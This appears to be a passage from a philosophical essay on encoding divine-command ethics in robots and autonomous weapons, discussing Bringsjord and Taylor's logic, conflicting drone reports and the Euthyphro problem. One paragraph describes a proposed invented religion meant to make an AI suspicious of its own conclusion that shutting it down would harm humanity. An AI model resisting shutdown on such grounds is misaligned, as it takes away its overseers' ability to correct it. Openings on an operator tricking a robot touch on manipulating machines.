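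The layer would help with Briggs's first trick, since it would check an order to go straight just as it would check an order to knock down the tower. But the check works only if someone has entered the fact that going straight will knock the tower down. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also admitted that the lab's system did not yet meet their requirement. The robot's main software ran the ethical reasoner only in situations that seemed ethically charged, and driving forward rarely seems ethically charged.

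The 2021 paper deals with conflicting reports. In its scenario, a NATO squad must decide whether to destroy an old hospital that terrorists may be using and where there may still be civilians. The squad has a high-altitude drone, two low-altitude drones, one of them faulty, and a radar that can see through walls. It needs to know whether people inside are planning an attack and whether any civilians are among them, but the machines' reports conflict. The high-altitude drone detects nobody. Because its premises include the fact that it was built for such scans, it deduces that the building is empty. The deduction is valid, but the premise that the drone would have detected anyone inside may be false.

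The 2021 method records who believes what instead of adding every report to the robot's premises. Adding them all would create a contradiction, from which the robot could prove anything. By contrast, "the drone believes that the building is empty" and "the radar believes that it is not" are consistent with each other. An adjudicating program then grades each claim on four levels. At the lowest, the program believes that at least one other agent accepts the claim. At the second, accepting the claim is more reasonable than withholding judgment, and at the third, it is more reasonable than denying the claim. At the highest, every agent accepts it.

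"More reasonable" here means roughly that more agents believe it. The formal definition is looser, requiring only that for every agent on one side there be some agent on the other, so a single believer could satisfy it against any number of opponents. Even a proper count would be flawed, since two drones with the same fault would outnumber one accurate radar.

The same device could record that one overseer believes God commands an act and another believes God forbids it, without making the robot's premises inconsistent. But counting believers would be an odd way to settle what God commands, and counting would give limited protection against Briggs's operator. The robot could reject the claim that the red tower is green by counting two working cameras against it, but it could not use a camera to disprove the claim that the tower's owner has given it away.

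## Objections to building a robot's ethics on divine commands

Hardly anyone has criticized Bringsjord and Taylor's chapter in print, and Nevins's note about the lack of religious reasoning is among the sharpest published comments. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) cite the chapter along with other work by Bringsjord's group but don't discuss it separately. They credit the group as the first they know of to put philosophically justifiable principles into deontic logic. The more serious objections come from two older debates, one among philosophers since Plato about divine-command theory, and one among computer scientists about whether a machine should follow a single ethical theory.

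### Abhorrent commands

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In the modern version, the question is whether God commands acts because they are right, or whether they are right because God commands them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* explains that both answers are a problem for the theory. If God commands acts because they are already right, morality doesn't come from God. If God's command makes them right, people would be obliged to inflict suffering for fun if God told them to.

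The medieval philosopher William of Ockham accepted the second answer, and wrote that theft and adultery would be obligatory if God commanded them. Robert Adams, a leading modern defender of the theory, reads this as a claim only about what is logically possible, since God's character rules out such commands in practice. In Adams's own version, an act is wrong because a loving God has forbidden it, and such a God would not command cruelty for its own sake. Critics ask whether God's love then has to meet some standard outside God. William Alston replied that God is the standard. Every explanation of goodness stops somewhere, and he thought stopping at God was no more arbitrary than stopping at an abstract principle.

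Adams's answer is a good one for a believer, but it is hard to transfer to a robot. Let $L$ mean that God is loving. The principle that a divine command creates a requirement becomes

$$(Gp \wedge L)\,R\,p$$

After the overseers enter $L$ once as a premise, the robot derives the same obligations as before, including any cruel ones. $L$ makes a difference only with further premises about what a loving God would not command, such as $L \rightarrow \neg Gc$, where $c$ is the torture of a prisoner. An overseer who later entered $Gc$ would then make the premises inconsistent, and a check before deployment, which seems well worth doing, could catch the mistake. But somebody has to decide what a loving God would not command, and they can't derive that from the list of commands. Kai Nielsen made much the same objection to divine-command theory itself, arguing that believers who judge that God is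 good must already have a standard of goodness that does not come from God's commands.

The hardest case in scripture is God's command to Abraham to kill his son Isaac. Adams favors the Kantian answer, that God gives no such command, but Quinn argues that Adams has not shown it to be better than Kierkegaard's.

Quinn's reading of another passage is more worrying for anyone programming a weapon. God forbids theft in the Ten Commandments but tells the Israelites in Exodus to plunder the Egyptians. Quinn suggested that theft means taking what is not one's due, so the plunder was not theft, because God had commanded it. The same reasoning could apply to murder. If a killing that God commands is not murder, adding one command to the robot's list would exempt a killing from the prohibition, and a theorem prover would find no contradiction. Quinn thought that only God has the authority to change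 an act's moral character in this way, but people write the robot's list, so in practice they would have that power.

Michael Boylan argues that if Abraham had killed Isaac, his neighbors would have had to judge him a murderer, because they could not tell a genuine command from a delusion. People near an armed robot are in the same position. The robot is in a worse position than Abraham, because he experienced being commanded, while it has only a formula that someone entered. Adams holds that believers keep their moral autonomy because they must interpret God's commands and stay self-critical about their interpretations. The robot cannot do this, so its overseers would have to do it in advance.

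The Kantian answer is therefore the safer policy for a weapon, whichever philosopher is right about Abraham. Overseers should treat any apparent command to kill an innocent person as an error in the premises.

Amir Saemi has suggested a different solution, which is to read scriptural injunctions as legal rather than moral. Akhlaghi (2025) raises doubts about Saemi's argument and about his analogy with the ethics and laws of war. Even if Saemi is right, the distinction is more useful to a believer reading scripture than to a robot, which would carry out a legal requirement just as it would a moral one.

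### Disagreement about what God commands

People who accept divine-command theory still disagree about which God, which text and whose interpretation to follow. The usual reply is that secular people have the same problem, because they have to choose among moral traditions just as believers have to choose among religious ones on the available evidence. That reply is reasonable for someone deciding how to live, but it is a weaker defense of the robot, because the robot's overseers would be choosing for everyone it interacts with.

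George Rautenbach and Maria Keet, computer scientists at the University of Cape Town, faced many such choices when they encoded the Ten Commandments as six principles for *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*. They dropped the tenth commandment, against coveting, because it concerns desires rather than actions. They also reduced the first four to "blasphemy is wrong," which removed the duty to rest on the Sabbath. That duty is important to Nevins, whose first question in his opinion is whether Jews are liable for Sabbath labor that machines do on their behalf.

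Rautenbach and Keet also counted animals and nature, along with humans, among the things whose treatment matters morally. Taken literally, their principle against killing would stop a farm robot from slaughtering a chicken, although most Christians believe God allows this.

Bringsjord and Taylor's scheme lets a Christian user add principles but not remove any, on the grounds that every sect follows at least the Ten Commandments. This suits a church with extra rules, but it doesn't help a pacifist and a believer in just war, who accept the same commandment against killing and disagree about what it covers.

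Overseers today might ask a language model to draft the list of commands, but it might produce a list that no actual believer holds. *FaithfulBench* (2026), which tests whether a model's advice upholds the user's own faith, cites findings that models give uneven advice about joining and leaving different religions and reduce distinct Catholic claims to general ones. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) warns of systems that present one tradition's interpretation as the religion itself. Skytland (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, reports a 31-point drop on faith and spirituality and attributes the models' weaker performance to training that favors broad acceptability over coherent theological reasoning.

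The logic has an advantage here because it requires people to write the commands down, so a Catholic and a Calvinist can both read the premises and say where they disagree. The overseers could keep only the commands that the traditions share, such as a prohibition on killing the innocent, but secular law already prohibits that, so a robot limited to shared commands would hardly need a religious code. Other people have most reason to reject the commands that would make the code distinctively religious.

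### The missing religious reasoning

Nevins's remark about the chapter resembles an older complaint about Quinn's book, one of the chapter's sources. Chandler wrote that the book defends divine-command theory against objections said to be logically decisive but makes little attempt to show that the theory is attractive, which gives the book "a rather narrow formalist aspect".

Nevins's own opinion uses a kind of reasoning that the chapter leaves out. He starts from practical questions, considers the relevant concepts in Jewish law, and reaches conclusions that he hopes will serve as models for later cases. In that kind of reasoning, a command is a starting point, and most of the reasoning goes into applying it to a case that nobody had foreseen. The divine-command logic covers the last step, after someone has decided what the command means for the case.

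Many religious ethics also rely on more than commands. Presbyterian Outlook's *Teaching AI about ethics and the gospel* (2024) notes that some trace their rules to explicit divine commands, while others treat basic principles as part of how humans are made. On Aquinas's view, lying is bad for people because of the nature God gave them, much as drinking gasoline is. A robot would need premises about human nature to reason this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002), even leading divine-command theorists such as Adams and Alston, and eventually Quinn, held that God's will accounts for obligation and related concepts, such as permission, but not for moral goodness or virtue.

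The obvious defense is that believers will supply the theology. This is reasonable, but the theological work can't be cleanly separated from the technical work. *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025) compared how theologians and software developers without strong religious ties understood the translation of religious principles into software, and found that the two groups saw the same designs differently. The logic itself also contains some theology. For example, a rule that nothing overrides a divine command is a claim about God that believers could dispute.

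Religion also gives people a motive to act morally. According to Rautenbach and Keet, divine-command theorists typically hold that God makes morality known, gives it meaning, and motivates people with eternal rewards and punishments. A robot would have to be told what is right by its overseers, and the prospect of heaven or hell would not motivate it. Drexel, in *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, argues that the motive is what matters. He says that religious commitment improves outcomes ranging from charitable giving to criminal reoffending more than secular interventions do, while professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues. He suggests giving AI models something like the doctrine of original sin, so that they distrust their own seemingly good intentions.

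If Drexel is right about people, the divine-command logic omits the part of religion that changes behavior. But people need a motive because they can know their duty and still fail to do it. A robot has other weaknesses, but it doesn't have this one if its control software carries out every obligation it proves.

Language models are more like people in this respect. *JaleesBench* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy about a religious tradition from the moral character it shows in practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked on moral character with a Catholic priest and other prominent Christians, according to the New York Times article *Anthropic Wants Claude to Be Moral. Is Religion Really the Answer?* The company says it wants Claude to be a virtuous agent, which is very different from giving it a list of commands.

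### Whether the theory has to be true

The ten-line proof that a robot must not fire on an innocent person still works if $Gp$ means "the general staff orders that p" instead of "God commands that p". It would also work for a company's board or a character in a novel, because the rules of proof depend only on the shape of the formulas, not on who gives the commands.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of divine-command theory. A normative version holds that there is one supreme obligation, to obey God, and that every other obligation follows from what God commands. A metaethical version is about what obligation *is*, for instance that being obligatory is the same as being commanded by God. The robot needs at most something like the normative version, and even that does not require God to exist. The encyclopedia's example is that privates ought to obey lieutenants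 even if a glitch in promotions has left the army with no lieutenants.

One can fairly object that the chapter mechanizes obedience and that its proofs don't depend on the word "divine". *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) goes further and proposes an openly invented religion, "Simulation Theology", as a worldview for AI systems. An AI that internalized it would make respect for human choice its overriding constraint and would be especially suspicious of any conclusion of its own that shutting it down would harm humanity. The theology's purpose is to produce this conduct, and no one except perhaps the AI has to believe it.

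The best reply is that the theory's truth matters to the people who choose the premises. Few would accept that nothing can override a general's order, but believers may accept this about God's commands because of what they think God is like. The theory gives them a reason to adopt the rule, even though the theorem prover doesn't use that reason. The same is true of other ethical theories, since a utilitarian program would run just as well if utilitarianism were false.

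That reply would succeed if the robot worked from God's actual commands. But Bringsjord and Taylor write of "perceived divine commands", so the robot follows the rule that whatever its overseers believe God commands is required. Divine-command theory doesn't support that rule, because overseers can be wrong about what God commands. The theory would justify the robot's rule only if we also assumed that the overseers had understood God correctly, which believers of different kinds dispute.

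Some metaethical disputes would also change what the robot does. Some philosophers hold that obligations come from what God wills, even if God never commanded it. Adams compares this to an unpleasant game in which one player incurs guilt for failing to guess the other's wishes. Defenders of the view point to marriage, where "You didn't tell me to!" is a poor excuse for not helping to empty the dishwasher. If only commands count, a robot with a complete list of them can prove that an act is permissible when nothing on the list rules it out. It can't prove this from the list if God's unexpressed will also counts. Philosophers also dispute whether God's commands cause obligations or are identical with them, but this makes no difference to what the robot does.

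*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are objective, as mathematical truths are, an AI that was a genuine moral agent could discover and adopt them whether or not its designers wanted it to. The divine-command robot could not do that, because it learns what God commands only from people. It is therefore easier to control, but it can't correct the people who instruct it.

### One theory or several

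Kim and colleagues want machines to use "independently justified" principles, meaning principles supported by ethical theory rather than by observations of what people value. They worry about deriving an "ought" from an "is". The fact that some people believe God forbids an act does not imply an obligation without a further premise, such as that machines ought to do whatever their overseers believe God commands. But Kim and colleagues consider a similar premise, that machines ought to have our values no matter what, and point out that it would itself need justification.

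Kim and colleagues offer three tests, all of which an action must pass. The first requires that the agent could rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way. Stealing a watch because one can get away with it fails this test, since shops would tighten security if everyone did it. The second requires the action to produce at least as much total benefit as any alternative that passes the other two tests. The third forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. Kim and colleagues don't discuss Abraham, but the third test would presumably forbid him to kill Isaac even if God commanded it.

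Divine commands could still guide a robot's choice among the actions that pass the three philosophical tests. But a believer who thinks God's commands are supreme would reject this, because the robot would disobey any divine command that failed the tests. The tests are also open to dispute, and Kim and colleagues say their paper does not try to defend the particular principles they chose.

Rautenbach and Keet object that a machine with only one ethical theory is bound to conflict with people who hold another. They prefer to let each person or business choose the theory. Their format, Genet, stores a theory in a few kilobytes, including its principles, whose interests count, and whether actions or consequences are judged. They reasoned through three cases under four theories.

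| Case | Utilitarianism | Egoism | Kantianism | Divine commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runaway train will kill five people unless the system diverts it, which will kill one | Divert | Divert | Do not divert | Do not divert |
| A drunk alcoholic asks her care robot for another drink | Refuse | Refuse | Serve | Either |
| A smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal | Tell the police | Tell the parents | Tell the police | Tell the police |

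Some of these verdicts are poorly supported. In the marijuana case, Rautenbach and Keet found only one relevant commandment, the one against lying, and concluded that the home should tell the police. But keeping quiet isn't lying, and a robot that acted only on proofs could not derive a duty to report from that commandment. In the alcohol case, the commandments give no guidance, so the manufacturer decides.

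Choosing a theory for each user also does little for other people the robot affects. Rautenbach and Keet give the example of a smart home that detects domestic abuse. It may call the police if it acts for the whole family, but may decide not to if it acts for the abusive husband. The problem is starker with a weapon, because the people it might shoot would have no say in the choice of theory, however many its owners could choose from.

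The single-theory objection applies more to a particular robot running the divine-command logic than to Bringsjord's lab, whose 2006 method works with any code that someone can formalize. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), which cites the chapter, shows how theories might combine. Philosophers usually state the doctrine as allowing an act with a harmful side effect only if the act itself is not forbidden and certain other conditions are met. Another code has to determine which acts are forbidden, and divine commands could be that code. Double effect could then help with cases that a simple command leaves unclear, such as a strike on an arms depot that will foreseeably injure a passer-by.

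*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) turns from rules to character, drawing on a theory in which people learn virtue from those they admire. Bringsjord's ethical hierarchy, from about the same time, also includes heroic acts that no one is obliged to perform. These theories need a more expressive logic. The lab's example in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* is the sentence "If the robot had been more empathetic, Officer Smith would have thrived," which the ordinary "if" of formal logic cannot express.

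Other researchers have formalized ethical theories that offer a way to justify their own principles. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes the work of Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts contradicts themselves unless they accept that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being. A computer can check that argument as well as apply its conclusion. The logic in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* likewise starts from a test that a principle must pass. The divine-command logic has no comparable argument or test, because no theorem prover can establish what God has commanded.

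If several codes were formalized, overseers could require a weapon to prove that firing is permissible under all of them. This would give each group of believers and unbelievers a veto. The requirement would suit a weapon fairly well, because a weapon can usually hold fire. It would work badly for the system controlling the runaway train, because utilitarianism forbids leaving the train on its course and Kantianism, as Rautenbach and Keet apply it, forbids diverting it.
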